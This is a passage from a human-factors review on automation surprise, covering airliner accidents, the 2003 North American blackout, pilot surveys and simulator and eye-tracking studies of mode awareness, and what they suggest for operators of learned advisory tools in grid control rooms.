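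In February 1990 an A320 crashed on its approach to Bangalore. According to Vakil, the crew began the final approach in vertical speed mode, in which the autothrust adds power as needed to hold the commanded speed. They then switched to "idle open descent", a fuel-saving mode for descending from high altitude. In that mode the engines stay at idle, and the speed depends on how steeply the nose points down. The aircraft slowed to 25 knots below its approach speed of 132 knots.

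The crew remarked on the mode and discussed how to get out of it, but did not do so. Vakil reports speculation that they still expected the automation to add power. If so, they had identified the mode correctly but misunderstood what it would do. However, neither pilot appears to have been watching the airspeed, so the case fits the complacency theory about as well as it fits a faulty mental model.

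Pilots still had the same expectation 23 years later. In July 2013 the pilot flying Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on his approach to San Francisco and selected a mode that began to climb the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a hold mode, which leaves the levers where they are, but he thought it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The aircraft slowed, struck the seawall in front of the runway and broke up, and three passengers died. The contributing factors listed by the US investigators included the complexity of these systems and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

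### Amsterdam: sound logic and a bad sensor

Automation can also follow its rules exactly while acting on a false measurement. In February 2009 Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a 737-800, was at about 2,000 feet on its approach to Amsterdam when the captain's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus eight feet. The autothrottle relied on that reading and closed the throttles, as it should just before touchdown. The autopilot, which used the working altimeter on the other side, kept following the approach path and raised the nose as the speed fell. The crew had joined the path from above and needed to slow down anyway, so idle thrust did not look odd at first. The aircraft stalled, and nine people died.

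Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what data each mode uses, and one of their examples is altitude from the captain's radio altimeter. This makes the accident one of the better arguments for structural knowledge. Pilots who saw the false reading could have predicted that the throttles would close if they knew where the autothrottle got its height, but not if they knew only what it normally does on an approach.

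### Nagoya and Lion Air 610

An airliner pilot's control column moves the elevators, which are attached to the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. A separate trim system tilts the whole stabilizer, so a crew can push the nose one way while the automation pushes it the other. On 26 April 1994, the pilots of an A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally engaged go-around mode, which raises the nose and adds power to abandon a landing. In Vakil's account, they used the elevators to keep descending while the automation trimmed the stabilizer nose-up against them. When they decided to climb, the elevators and stabilizer both raised the nose, and the aircraft pitched up sharply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The accident was the main reason for the FAA's 1996 study.

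The first Boeing 737 MAX crash, Lion Air flight 610, involved a system that the pilots had never heard of. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) trims the nose down in some conditions so that the MAX will handle like the previous 737. Barshi, Degani and colleagues argue in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the confusion on the flight began before MCAS activated.

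As the aircraft took off in October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall. The cause was a faulty left-side sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Seconds later, alerts showed that the left and right sides disagreed about airspeed and altitude. Each side of a 737 has its own sensors and computers, and the crew must work out which to believe. The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer did not respond at first and then had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that the crew completed it. Barshi and colleagues take these as signs of stress, though they have to infer a good deal from the cockpit recording. For instance, it contains no explicit sign that either pilot noticed that only the captain's column was shaking.

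The crew then raised the flaps, which is normal after take-off but also armed MCAS, and MCAS began to trim the nose down. On a 737, pulling back on the column ordinarily stops nose-down trim, because a switch under the cockpit floor cuts out the trim motor. MCAS disables that switch. Pulling back would therefore stop nose-down trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS, and a pilot who did not know which was acting could not predict the result. Barshi and colleagues call this apparent non-determinism, because a designer can predict the machine's behaviour completely but it seems random to the pilot. An operator using a learned advisory would be in much the same position, except that no designer could supply the missing rule.

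The captain still kept the aircraft flying by bringing the trim back with a thumb switch on his control column each of the 21 times MCAS activated. He never mentioned this to the first officer and may not have been fully conscious of it. When he handed over the controls, the first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people aboard. The captain seems to have had enough behavioural knowledge to manage a system he had never heard of.

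The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about MCAS and had reviewed the procedure for disabling it, so the obvious remedy of telling crews about the system may not have been enough. If Barshi and colleagues are right about the first accident, their account helps explain why. A crew who know about one hidden function must still recognize it while the control column shakes and the instruments contradict one another.

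### The blackout of August 2003

A well-known case from grid control rooms is the blackout of the afternoon of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A task force from the two countries traced its start to Ohio, where the alarm program in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy had stopped working at 14:14. The program gave no sign that it had failed, and the operators carried on as though the lack of alarms meant that nothing was wrong. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three of the utility's high-voltage lines touched trees and tripped. Other companies telephoned about problems on the network, but their reports did not match the operators' screens. Shortly before 16:06 another major line tripped, and the failures spread too fast to stop.

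The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw reliability in the region, might have seen the danger sooner, but its state estimator was out of action for much of the afternoon. Soon after noon the estimator had produced a poor solution because it had the wrong status for a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off its automatic runs to look for the problem, corrected the status, and forgot to switch them back on. When staff restarted them at about 14:40, the estimator failed again because another line had tripped in the meantime and it still treated that line as in service. The estimator did not run automatically as normal again until 16:04.

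Neither failure came from a misunderstanding of how the software computed its results. The estimator's staff found the bad input both times but forgot a setting. FirstEnergy's operators, like Degani with his cruise control, could not see what state the system was in. A light showing that the alarm program was still running would have helped them more than a lesson in its logic.

A learned advisory that took its data from the state estimator would be exposed to the same faults. If the estimator had the wrong status for a line, the advisory might recommend something strange, or something wrong that looked ordinary. Checking the recommendation with a power-flow program would not help if that program used the same bad data. The operator would have to decide whether an odd recommendation came from a false input or was a sound response to something people had overlooked.

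## Surveys and interviews of working pilots

Accident and incident reports leave out the many flights on which a surprise had no serious consequences, so researchers have also asked pilots about surprises, using questionnaires or interviews that followed the same people for months. The answers suggest that surprises are common and mostly harmless. They are weaker evidence about why surprises happen, because pilots can describe only what they noticed, and they can't tell that a belief is wrong until something exposes the error.

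### How many pilots the automation still surprises

Wiener put his statement about surprises to Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and again in 1987. Feary and colleagues report that he asked almost 300 pilots and about 55 per cent agreed. Sarter and Woods give the same figure for pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, so the problem extended beyond beginners. A second statement said that the 757 still had modes and features the pilot didn't understand. Feary and colleagues put agreement at about 30 per cent, and Sarter and Woods at about 20 per cent. The lower figure may cover only the more experienced pilots.

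Sarter and Woods sent both statements to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them and 45 per cent that it had modes they did not understand. (Feary and colleagues later cited this as a survey of Airbus A320 pilots, with 40 per cent for the second figure. Both details are wrong.)

Only 15 per cent of the pilots returned the form, so the result depends heavily on who chose to reply. The 67 per cent who agreed were about 90 pilots. The true share at the airline could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the other pilots would have agreed, to 95 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the form also asked for detailed descriptions of surprises, so pilots who had one to describe had more reason to reply.

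Experience made a large difference. Among the 104 pilots who had never flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit, 72 per cent said the automation still surprised them and 54 per cent said it had modes they didn't understand. Among the 19 who had, the figures were 42 and 11 per cent. Nineteen is a small group, but the results followed the same pattern when pilots were compared by hours on the 737-300. Of those with under 1,200 hours, 79 per cent said they were still surprised, compared with fewer than half of those with more.

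Some of that improvement could reflect growing confidence rather than knowledge. Sarter and Woods warn that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a device, especially one that gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Pilots can also work around the modes they find confusing, which leaves them little reason to learn more.

Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed a much larger group in the mid-1990s, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Flight Safety Digest* (1999) reprinted the results. Airlines in the Asia-Pacific region distributed 5,023 forms, and 1,268 pilots replied. Sixty-one per cent agreed that some things about the automation still surprised them. Only about 10 per cent thought that automation had gone too far, and 9 per cent thought that their flight management computer had too many modes. Most of the pilots who reported surprises therefore did not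 think that automation had gone too far.

About half the pilots agreed that the automation coped badly with last-minute changes from air traffic control. One described taking off from a short runway, which required high power, and then being told to level off at a very low altitude. The aircraft began to level off just after the nose lifted, but the autothrottle stayed in a mode that left the power unchanged. The pilot had to make quick selections on the panel to keep the aircraft below its flap speed limit.

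### What the surprises were about

The descriptions that Sarter and Woods collected are more useful to an instructor than the percentages. Pilots sent in 63 reports about vertical navigation, more than about any other subject. In 25 of these, they said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it.

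In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew leveled off but left the old cruise altitude in the flight management computer. The aircraft then flew past its displayed descent point without descending, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots eventually started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the path, and the speed rose to the maximum limit. Another common surprise occurred when pilots lowered the cruise speed on one page of the computer. The system didn't copy the new speed to the descent page, so the aircraft accelerated at the top of the descent when the pilots expected it to slow down.

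A lesson on what data each mode uses could have prepared pilots for both of these, but it would have done little to prevent the rejected data entries described in 54 reports. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same altitude restriction, and the error message did not help pilots find the right format. The obvious remedy was to use a single version. A learned advisory tool in a grid control room could cause a subtler form of this problem, because a vendor could retrain it and change its recommendations without changing anything else the operator sees on the screen.

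Besides collecting pilots' recollections, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews converting to the 737-300 in a training simulator. Late in the course, they saw the same kinds of difficulty that experienced pilots had reported. For example, a pilot might be able to describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but have trouble applying this knowledge to an aborted one.

Feary and colleagues surveyed FedEx pilots who flew the MD-11, a three-engined airliner. They mailed a questionnaire with the pilots' schedules and received 203 replies, a 37 per cent return. Only 23 per cent of these pilots had previously flown an aircraft with a computerised cockpit. The researchers listed particular surprises and asked the pilots how often they had experienced each one.

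| Surprise | Pilots who had met it at least occasionally |
|---|---|
| Aircraft slowed down too early in descent or approach | 64% |
| Unexplained altitude error | 58% |
| Unpredictable speed target | 47% |
| Aircraft missed an altitude restriction | 43% |
| Unexplained error message | 39% |

Fewer than a quarter of the pilots thought that the company's courses adequately covered the system's speed logic, its vertical navigation, or how to read the flight mode annunciator. Several wrote that surprises came from not understanding the system and became rarer with experience. One thought a pilot needed at least 60 landings with the automated vertical mode to become proficient. These answers show that pilots wanted more training, but not that it would have reduced the surprises. Feary and colleagues later used a simulator to test whether training would do so.

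Ninety-eight per cent of the pilots said they always or usually used the speed display to monitor the automation, and 94 per cent the altitude display, but only 59 per cent the flight mode annunciator. That would help explain why crews tend to discover surprises through the aircraft's movement.

### How often surprises happen

Pilots who agree that the automation still surprises them may be surprised every week or once in a career. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, tried to measure the frequency by surveying 200 Dutch airline pilots, and estimated about three surprises a year for each pilot. The typical pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, or 336 a year, so the rate was about one surprise in 110 flights.

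Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. One of the 180 events that pilots described led to damage. If a pilot has three surprises a year and roughly a tenth are serious enough to report, that pilot would have a reportable event about every three years. De Boer and Hurts give a range of one to three years.

The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Their answers included some very brief surprises. One pilot had programmed a new approach while already flying one, and the aircraft could turn back towards the start of the approach. The pilot wrote that the reason was clear, but that it was still surprising for a fraction of a second. Better knowledge of the logic could hardly have prevented that surprise. De Boer and Hurts also found more surprises among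 pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours. The first two findings fit an explanation based on knowledge, but the third looks more like an effect of tiredness.

In *Startle and surprise in helicopter operations*, Vlaskamp, Pollitt and colleagues (2025) asked 234 helicopter pilots whether anything had ever startled or surprised them in flight, and 96 per cent said yes. Of the 207 events the researchers classified, 19 (about 9 per cent) were automation surprises. The largest group was 44 failures with no clear cause, a few of which could have been automation surprises that the pilot never worked out. Each pilot described only one event, so the 9 per cent is a share of memorable events, not a rate. The researchers caution that people tend to remember events as less severe than they seemed at the time, which could affect the Dutch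 figures on severity too.

### Testing the complacency and sensemaking models

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker used the Dutch survey to test the complacency model against the sensemaking model. They favored the sensemaking model, based on whether the surprise had reduced the pilot's trust, who had discovered it, and what had caused it. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, particularly on causes.

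Of the 180 pilots who described an event, 106 (59 per cent) said their trust in the automation had not changed, and only 17 rated their loss of trust in the upper half of a six-point scale. This counts against the idea that a single contradiction sharply reduces trust. De Boer and Dekker also present a statistical test as support for the sensemaking model, but the test shows only that pilots did not spread their answers evenly over the six points. The result would have been just as significant if most pilots had chosen the greatest loss of trust. They also acknowledge that nobody has established a strong link between poor monitoring and reported trust. A pilot could have stopped checking the displays without reporting unusual trust.

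Eighty-nine per cent said they had noticed the surprise themselves, while 7 per cent credited an alerting system and 5 per cent the other pilot. De Boer and Dekker argue that a complacent pilot would more often have needed outside help. However, asking about the last time a pilot exclaimed "What is it doing now?" is likely to bring to mind events that the pilot noticed unaided. A survey also can't count a potential surprise that nobody discovered.

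The answers about causes matter most for training because they bear on whether pilots lacked knowledge. Pilots could tick several causes, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker report system malfunction at 63 per cent, wrong manual input at 24 per cent and lack of knowledge of aircraft systems at 19 per cent. They also report too much trust (38 cases, or 12 per cent) and lack of situational awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is going on (25 cases, or 8 per cent).

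These percentages seem to have different denominators. Thirty-eight is 12 per cent of the 315 reasons but 21 per cent of the 180 events. The 63 per cent, however, must be a share of events, because 63 per cent of 315 would be 198 malfunctions, more than the number of events. The figures for wrong input and lack of knowledge are probably shares of events too. If they were shares of reasons, only about three reasons would be left for the form's four other listed causes and its "other" box combined. On that assumption, the causes compare as follows.

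| Cause | Percentage as published | Approximate number of pilots | Share of 180 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | 113 | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | 43 | 24% |
| Too much trust | 12% | 38 | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | 19% | 34 | 19% |
| Lack of situational awareness | 8% | 25 | 14% |

Too much trust now ranks slightly ahead of lack of knowledge as a cause. Pilots also rated how often each cause contributes to automation surprises in general, on a scale from 1 to 6. Lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust 2.9, a small difference that counts slightly against the complacency model.

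The case for sensemaking therefore depends heavily on the 63 per cent who blamed a malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count these answers as a lack of understanding. They point out that "malfunction" could mean that the equipment was broken, that it worked but had a design error, or that it worked as intended and the pilot expected something else. They think the last is the most likely because aviation systems must meet strict certification requirements.

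Many of the events that pilots blamed on malfunctions may really have been misunderstandings, but the equipment's high reliability doesn't prove it. Surprises are rare too, and rare faults can make up a large share of rare events. If 63 per cent of three surprises a year involved a real fault, a pilot would meet such a fault about once every 180 flights. Whether that is plausible depends on how often sensors drop out, databases contain errors and computers need resetting, and the survey did not collect maintenance records. The form also had a separate box for lack of knowledge. About 113 pilots ticked malfunction and only 34 ticked lack of knowledge, so most of those who reported a malfunction can't have ticked both. They may have misjudged their own understanding, but their answers can't show that they did. De Boer and Dekker call for research into individual events to find out whether a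 faulty mental model lay behind them.

### Eighteen months on the A320

Pilots get comfortable with the automation quite quickly. Earl Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses followed pilots at Continental Airlines who were moving to the Boeing 757. The study began with 147 pilots and ended with 99. About a year after they started flying the aircraft in service, 97 per cent said they felt comfortable in it. Of those who said how long this had taken, almost half said two months or less.

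Pilots can feel comfortable with a system without understanding it. Edwin Hutchins of the University of California, San Diego, studied this difference with long interviews instead of rating scales. His study, *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, began with 15 pilots who were moving to the Airbus A320 from the DC-8, the Fokker 100 and the Boeing 737. Researchers interviewed them in the first days of training, during their first months in service, after about a year, and after about 18 months. In the later interviews, each pilot talked through the last flight on which he or she had been at the controls. For about half of the interviews, a researcher also watched from the cockpit's spare seat.

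On the A320, the pilot sets the target for a selected mode on the panel, while the flight management computer supplies the targets for a managed mode. Most of the pilots' conceptual problems concerned managed descents. In the main managed descent mode, the computer calculates a path that meets the altitude restrictions and lets the aircraft fly at the planned speeds with the engines at idle. A pilot has to understand that the speed is supposed to result from following the path. The pilots instead tended to reason with a few simple models, often tied to physical actions such as pulling back the thrust.

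Hutchins also measured how the pilots' language changed over interviews totalling 336,000 words. He tracked 22 terms connected with autoflight and took the frequency of a term as a sign of how prominent the idea was in pilots' minds. To see which ideas belonged together, he counted how often each term occurred near every other word. This gives each term a long list of counts, or vector, and he compared two terms *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

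cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The result is close to 1 if pilots use the two terms among the same words, and close to 0 if they do not. After a year, pilots talked more about selected modes than managed ones. At 18 months they still did, but words connected with managed modes were becoming more prominent. Hutchins concluded that pilots master selected modes first and that they had not fully grasped the managed descent mode even after 18 months.

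Word counts measure understanding only indirectly, since a pilot might talk about a mode often because it is familiar or because it keeps causing trouble. The number of pilots also fell from 15 to 14, then 13, and finally 7, so the interviews at 18 months describe fewer than half of the original group. The pilots who stayed may have differed from those who left.

Even so, the interviews found something that a questionnaire about surprises would probably miss. *After 18 months in service*, a summary slide, reports that pilots by then knew when to expect the automation to work well and when to expect problems, but still lacked clear and complete models of how it behaved. They had useful behavioural knowledge but little structural knowledge to support it. Operators of a learned advisory might likewise learn where it tends to go wrong without anyone explaining its weights. But the pilots needed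 many months of regular flying to learn this, and a vendor might retrain an advisory several times in the same period.

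## Simulator tests of what pilots know and notice

Unlike a questionnaire, a simulator lets researchers stage the rare event that exposes a gap in a pilot's knowledge and ask the pilot what the automation will do next. With an eye tracker, they can also record whether the pilot looked at the display that showed the answer.

These methods help to separate failures that look the same. Suppose again that an airliner flies level past its planned descent point because nobody dialled in a lower altitude. The pilot may never have learned that vertical navigation needs one to descend. Or the pilot might have learned the rule but not think of it during a busy arrival, or have it in mind but fail to notice that the altitude window still shows the cruise altitude. Explaining the rule helps only a pilot who never learned it. A pilot who forgets it under pressure needs practice at recalling it in flight,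 and one who misses the window needs a more conspicuous display or a firmer habit of checking.

### An hour on the 737-300

After their survey, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen flew the aircraft in service, and the other six had almost finished their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures. The researchers built the flight around problems they had found in the survey and in training sessions they had watched. In quiet moments, they asked the pilots what the automation would do in events there was no time to simulate.

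Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in less common situations and on questions about how the modes worked.

| Question or task | Result for the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the autothrottle without prompting |
| Predict the two main autothrottle labels during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
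| Say when go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew the height |
| Leave approach mode once it has locked on to the landing beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Say how vertical navigation holds speed in its two kinds of descent | 9 were right about one kind, 8 about the other |

An examiner testing grid operators on a learned advisory tool could grade their predictions in the same way, but could not grade the reasons they gave.

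The aborted take-off comes closest to showing whether pilots lacked knowledge or failed to recall it. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it, and 16 pilots did not disconnect it. When the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised their mistake. Two others weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 pilots did not understand what the autothrottle does during take-off, and that three understood it but could not apply what they knew. They call this second problem inert knowledge.

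That division is only approximate. Asking directly about the autothrottle gave the pilots a hint, and they were describing a procedure while the aircraft stood still. In a real abort, with a second or two to act, more of those who knew the rule might fail to recall it. Correct actions don't prove understanding either. One of the four pilots who disconnected the autothrottle thought this was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if it stayed connected.

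The simulator tests also showed that pilots can miss information disappearing from a display. On the final approach, at about 3,000 feet, the observer simulated a failure of the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path. Its symbol and the flight director bars disappeared from the main attitude display. Some pilots were looking straight at that display but took several minutes to notice, though Sarter and Woods did not time them exactly. Palmer's captain had missed the same kind of cue, a label that went blank.

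Once they had noticed, 54 per cent of the pilots could say what losing the beam would mean, and 15 per cent knew how the effects would differ below 1,500 feet. Not all 20 pilots seem to have answered, because 54 per cent of 20 isn't a whole number, while both figures fit a group of 13. Even with a louder warning, many of these pilots would have been unsure what the automation would do next.

At another point, eight of the 20 pilots engaged approach mode without first lowering the altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Five of the eight were experienced on the 737-300. The researchers saw an automation surprise happen, but they did not distinguish pilots who had forgotten the step from those who had never learned it.

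### What experience did not fix

Experience flying the aircraft in service helped pilots with situations that come up often. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to engage the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Nine of the experienced pilots could say what happens if a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, but none of the trainees could. However, Sarter and Woods found major differences between the two groups on only three tasks, which did not include the aborted take-off or leaving approach mode.

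Javaux built his theory of shrinking mental models to explain results like these, so they can't count as independent support for it.

Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, a condition they call miscalibration. In the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." The researchers thought such gaps might last because pilots habitually work around confusing modes and because the situations that would expose the gaps seldom arise.

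The evidence for miscalibration is indirect, though. Sarter and Woods compared these pilots' performance with other pilots' survey answers, and judged that the problems in the simulator were more numerous and severe than the survey had suggested. They had designed the flight to test known weak spots, so a high failure rate was likely. A better test would have each pilot rate their confidence before each question and compare the rating with the answer. The pilots' remarks do establish that some of them had been unaware of gaps in their knowledge.

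### Where pilots look

Sarter and Woods next studied the more automated Airbus A320. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000) reports a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a whole trip under realistic conditions. Sarter and Woods described the trouble as a lack of mode awareness, meaning knowledge and understanding of the automation's present and future behaviour, and argued that it is not simply a problem with the pilot. The term covers both never having learned a mode's rules and failing to notice that the mode has changed, so it can't be used to divide surprises between these two causes. In their general account of full-mission simulations, Woods and Sarter linked crews' difficulties to the design of the automation as well as to training, again without dividing those difficulties by cause.

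A team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tried to find out whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan poorly or because they don't know enough about what the system will do. Randall Mumaw of Boeing posed the question in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a set of slides for a London symposium. He, Sarter and Christopher Wickens recruited 20 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines, and had them fly an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a 747-400 simulator. The team tracked the pilots' eyes during the flight and tested their mental models afterwards. On three occasions, the experimenters made the flight mode annunciator show a mode that was wrong for that phase of flight, without changing the aircraft's behaviour.

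Two of the researchers have since summarised the results. According to Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, pilots spent on average only 2.5 per cent of the time looking at the annunciator. Their glances at it lasted 0.40 seconds, against 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give the share of mode changes that pilots had not looked at within 20 seconds:

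| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Pilot selected it | 34% |
| Automatic, and the pilot probably expected it | 31% |
| Automatic, and the pilot probably did not expect it | 40% |

It isn't obvious whether these figures are high, since nobody can stare at one display. But at 0.40 seconds a glance, 2.5 per cent of an hour comes to about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds. If pilots had scattered those glances at random, the chance of none falling within a given 20 seconds would have been

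e^(−20/16) ≈ 0.29,

or 29 per cent. The observed figures are no better than that. The calculation is rough, because pilots look at the annunciator more in some phases of flight than in others. Still, it suggests that a mode change did little to draw the pilot's eye, even though a green box appears around the new mode for ten seconds.

Mumaw argued in the slides that monitoring depends on knowledge, because pilots look for the changes they expect. The table modestly supports this, since pilots missed a larger share of automatic changes when the changes were unexpected, but only by nine percentage points. Where the argument does hold, pilots miss a change because they don't know to expect it, and drilling them to scan would not address the cause.

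Requiring pilots to call out each mode change has not ensured that they look at the new mode first. In a 2006 study by Björklund and colleagues, which Mumaw and colleagues also review, 12 pilots flew a 737 simulator between Amsterdam and London. Airline policy required them to look at each new mode on the annunciator and then call it out. They made 146 callouts for 521 mode changes, and in 114 of those callouts the pilot spoke before looking. Presumably many were naming the mode they expected to see.

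### Looking without understanding

The planted modes tested how pilots interpreted the annunciator when they looked at it. Eleven of the 20 pilots looked at the first wrong mode, and ten looked at each of the other two. In those 31 cases, only one pilot said the mode was wrong.

The cruise altitude trap gave a similar result. An altitude change during the cruise put the aircraft into a vertical navigation mode that would not start the descent by itself. Only four of the 20 pilots corrected this before the descent point. Nine others looked at the mode's label but did nothing. For the remaining seven, either the pilot never looked or the eye tracker lost the data.

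Some of these pilots surely didn't know what the labels meant, but a glance of 0.40 seconds may also be too short to take the label in. In a 2001 experiment that Sarter describes, Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots in mid-flight and asked what their instruments had shown. The pilots remembered speed and altitude well. They could often say that some mode had been engaged, but not which one. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the items they could recall.

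Some of the 747 pilots may also have noticed a planted mode but seen no reason to mention it, since the aircraft was flying normally. A pilot who trusts the airspeed and altitude over a label might reasonably say nothing. The cruise altitude trap is better evidence of whether pilots noticed, because ignoring the label there had a consequence.

The failures in these tests divide roughly as follows.

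| Test | Failures | Did not know the rule | Knew it but did not apply it | Did not look, or no eye data | Looked, but cause unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aborted take-off, 737-300 | 16 of 20 pilots | 13 | 3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cruise altitude trap, 747-400 | 16 of 20 pilots | Unknown | Unknown | 7 | 9 |
| Planted modes, 747-400 | 59 of 60 occasions | Unknown | Unknown | 29 | 30 |

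The 29 is probably too high. Mumaw and colleagues base other figures from this experiment on 17 pilots, which suggests that the eye tracker failed for three. Leaving out three pilots would reduce the 29 to 20. So in half to three-fifths of the missed planted modes, the pilot had looked at the wrong label and not remarked on it. Better scanning alone could not have prevented those misses. They also cannot all be attributed to missing knowledge, since some pilots forgot a rule, some did not take in the label, and a few may have noticed and kept quiet.

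*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out a further limit of the method. Operators may be aware of information they never looked at directly, so researchers also need to consider what operators say and do. Mumaw and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, in which a pilot can look at a display and still miss an error. If a crew sets the altimeter to 30.22 instead of 29.22, the aircraft is 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows, but the display looks normal. A pilot can catch the mistake only by working out beforehand roughly what the setting should be.

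### Small samples and older aircraft

All these percentages come from small groups. The 16 failures among Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots would be consistent with a true rate of about 56 to 94 per cent if the pilots had been picked at random, but they had volunteered or been approached by the airline's training department. The 737-300, A320 and 747-400 are designs from the 1980s, and pilots may behave differently with newer displays. In a 2015 study by Dill and Young, ten crews flew approaches in a NASA research cockpit, and at least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciator about 12 per cent of the time. The older figure of 2.5 per cent is for one pilot over a whole flight, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the older figure may be low for a modern crew.

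Nobody seems to have repeated the 747-400 experiment since 2020. Of the 20 eye-tracking studies Sarter reviewed in 2024, five were about monitoring the automation, and Dill and Young's was the most recent of those. She found the research sparse and hard to combine, because the studies differ in aircraft, phase of flight and measures. NASA researchers also tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator, but to examine whether training changes how pilots monitor (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*; Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021, *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*).

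## Experiments that taught pilots the automation's logic

To test whether teaching pilots a rule changes what they do, researchers have to teach some people how the automation works, teach others only the steps or nothing, and compare the two groups. Few researchers have done this, and the clearest result comes from an experiment in which volunteers operated an imaginary starship weapon. The experiment that taught participants the most about a real airliner's logic was too small to show whether the teaching worked.

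### A diagram of an imaginary machine

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, David Kieras and Susan Bovair proposed that knowing how a machine works inside helps people operate it only if they can use that knowledge to infer the steps they need to take. They thought the depth of the knowledge mattered much less. The paper begins with two conflicting intuitions. One is that such knowledge ought to help, and the other is that people can manage without it, since almost everybody can make a telephone call but very few people know how the telephone system works.

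The device was a control panel with an on/off switch, a three-position selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. The user's goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty volunteers learned ten procedures, two for when everything worked and eight for malfunctions. Half learned only the steps, by rote.

The other half first studied a diagram of the device, which the experimenters presented as the control panel for a phaser bank, a weapon on *Star Trek*'s Starship Enterprise. In the diagram, power from the ship flows through an energy booster into two accumulators, and the selector connects one accumulator or the other to the phasers. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that shows they are working, but the secondary accumulator has none. These volunteers had to pass a test on the diagram. Both groups then took identical lessons in the procedures.

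Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the malfunction procedures longer than necessary. When the booster failed, for instance, the official procedure had seven steps. The user turned on the power, selected the main accumulator, pressed its button, and reported an error only when nothing flashed. Someone who knew the diagram could see from the dark booster light that no power would reach anything else, and could report the error and shut down in four steps.

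The volunteers who had studied the diagram learned the procedures faster than the rote group. A week later, they remembered the procedures better and carried them out faster. The improvement was typically 20 per cent. They also found shortcuts far more often.

In a second experiment, volunteers had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the diagram reasoned directly from it and finished in almost the minimum time. The others found similarly correct procedures by trial and error, with much more effort. This supports Kieras and Bovair's explanation that the diagram helped because people could infer the steps from it.

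The diagram showed how the parts were connected and that they sometimes failed, but it didn't explain how an accumulator stores energy. Kieras reported in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that the *Star Trek* story was unimportant too. The useful part was knowing which component feeds which and what each light indicates. This structural knowledge is closer to knowing what data an autopilot mode uses than to knowing the engineering behind the mode.

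An autoflight system can surprise pilots by changing modes on its own, whereas this panel did nothing unless the user operated it. The experiments show that structural knowledge can help people find, remember and shorten procedures, but they did not test whether it helps people predict a machine that acts on its own.

### Facts without a framework

Hutchins argued in 1992 that an airline course can teach pilots plenty of facts about the automation without giving them anything to reason from. As Feary and colleagues summarise his criticism, pilots memorised procedures and learned one way to do each task, but not the alternatives or how they interacted. Hutchins expected a conceptual framework to shorten training, because people retain facts better when they can fit them into one.

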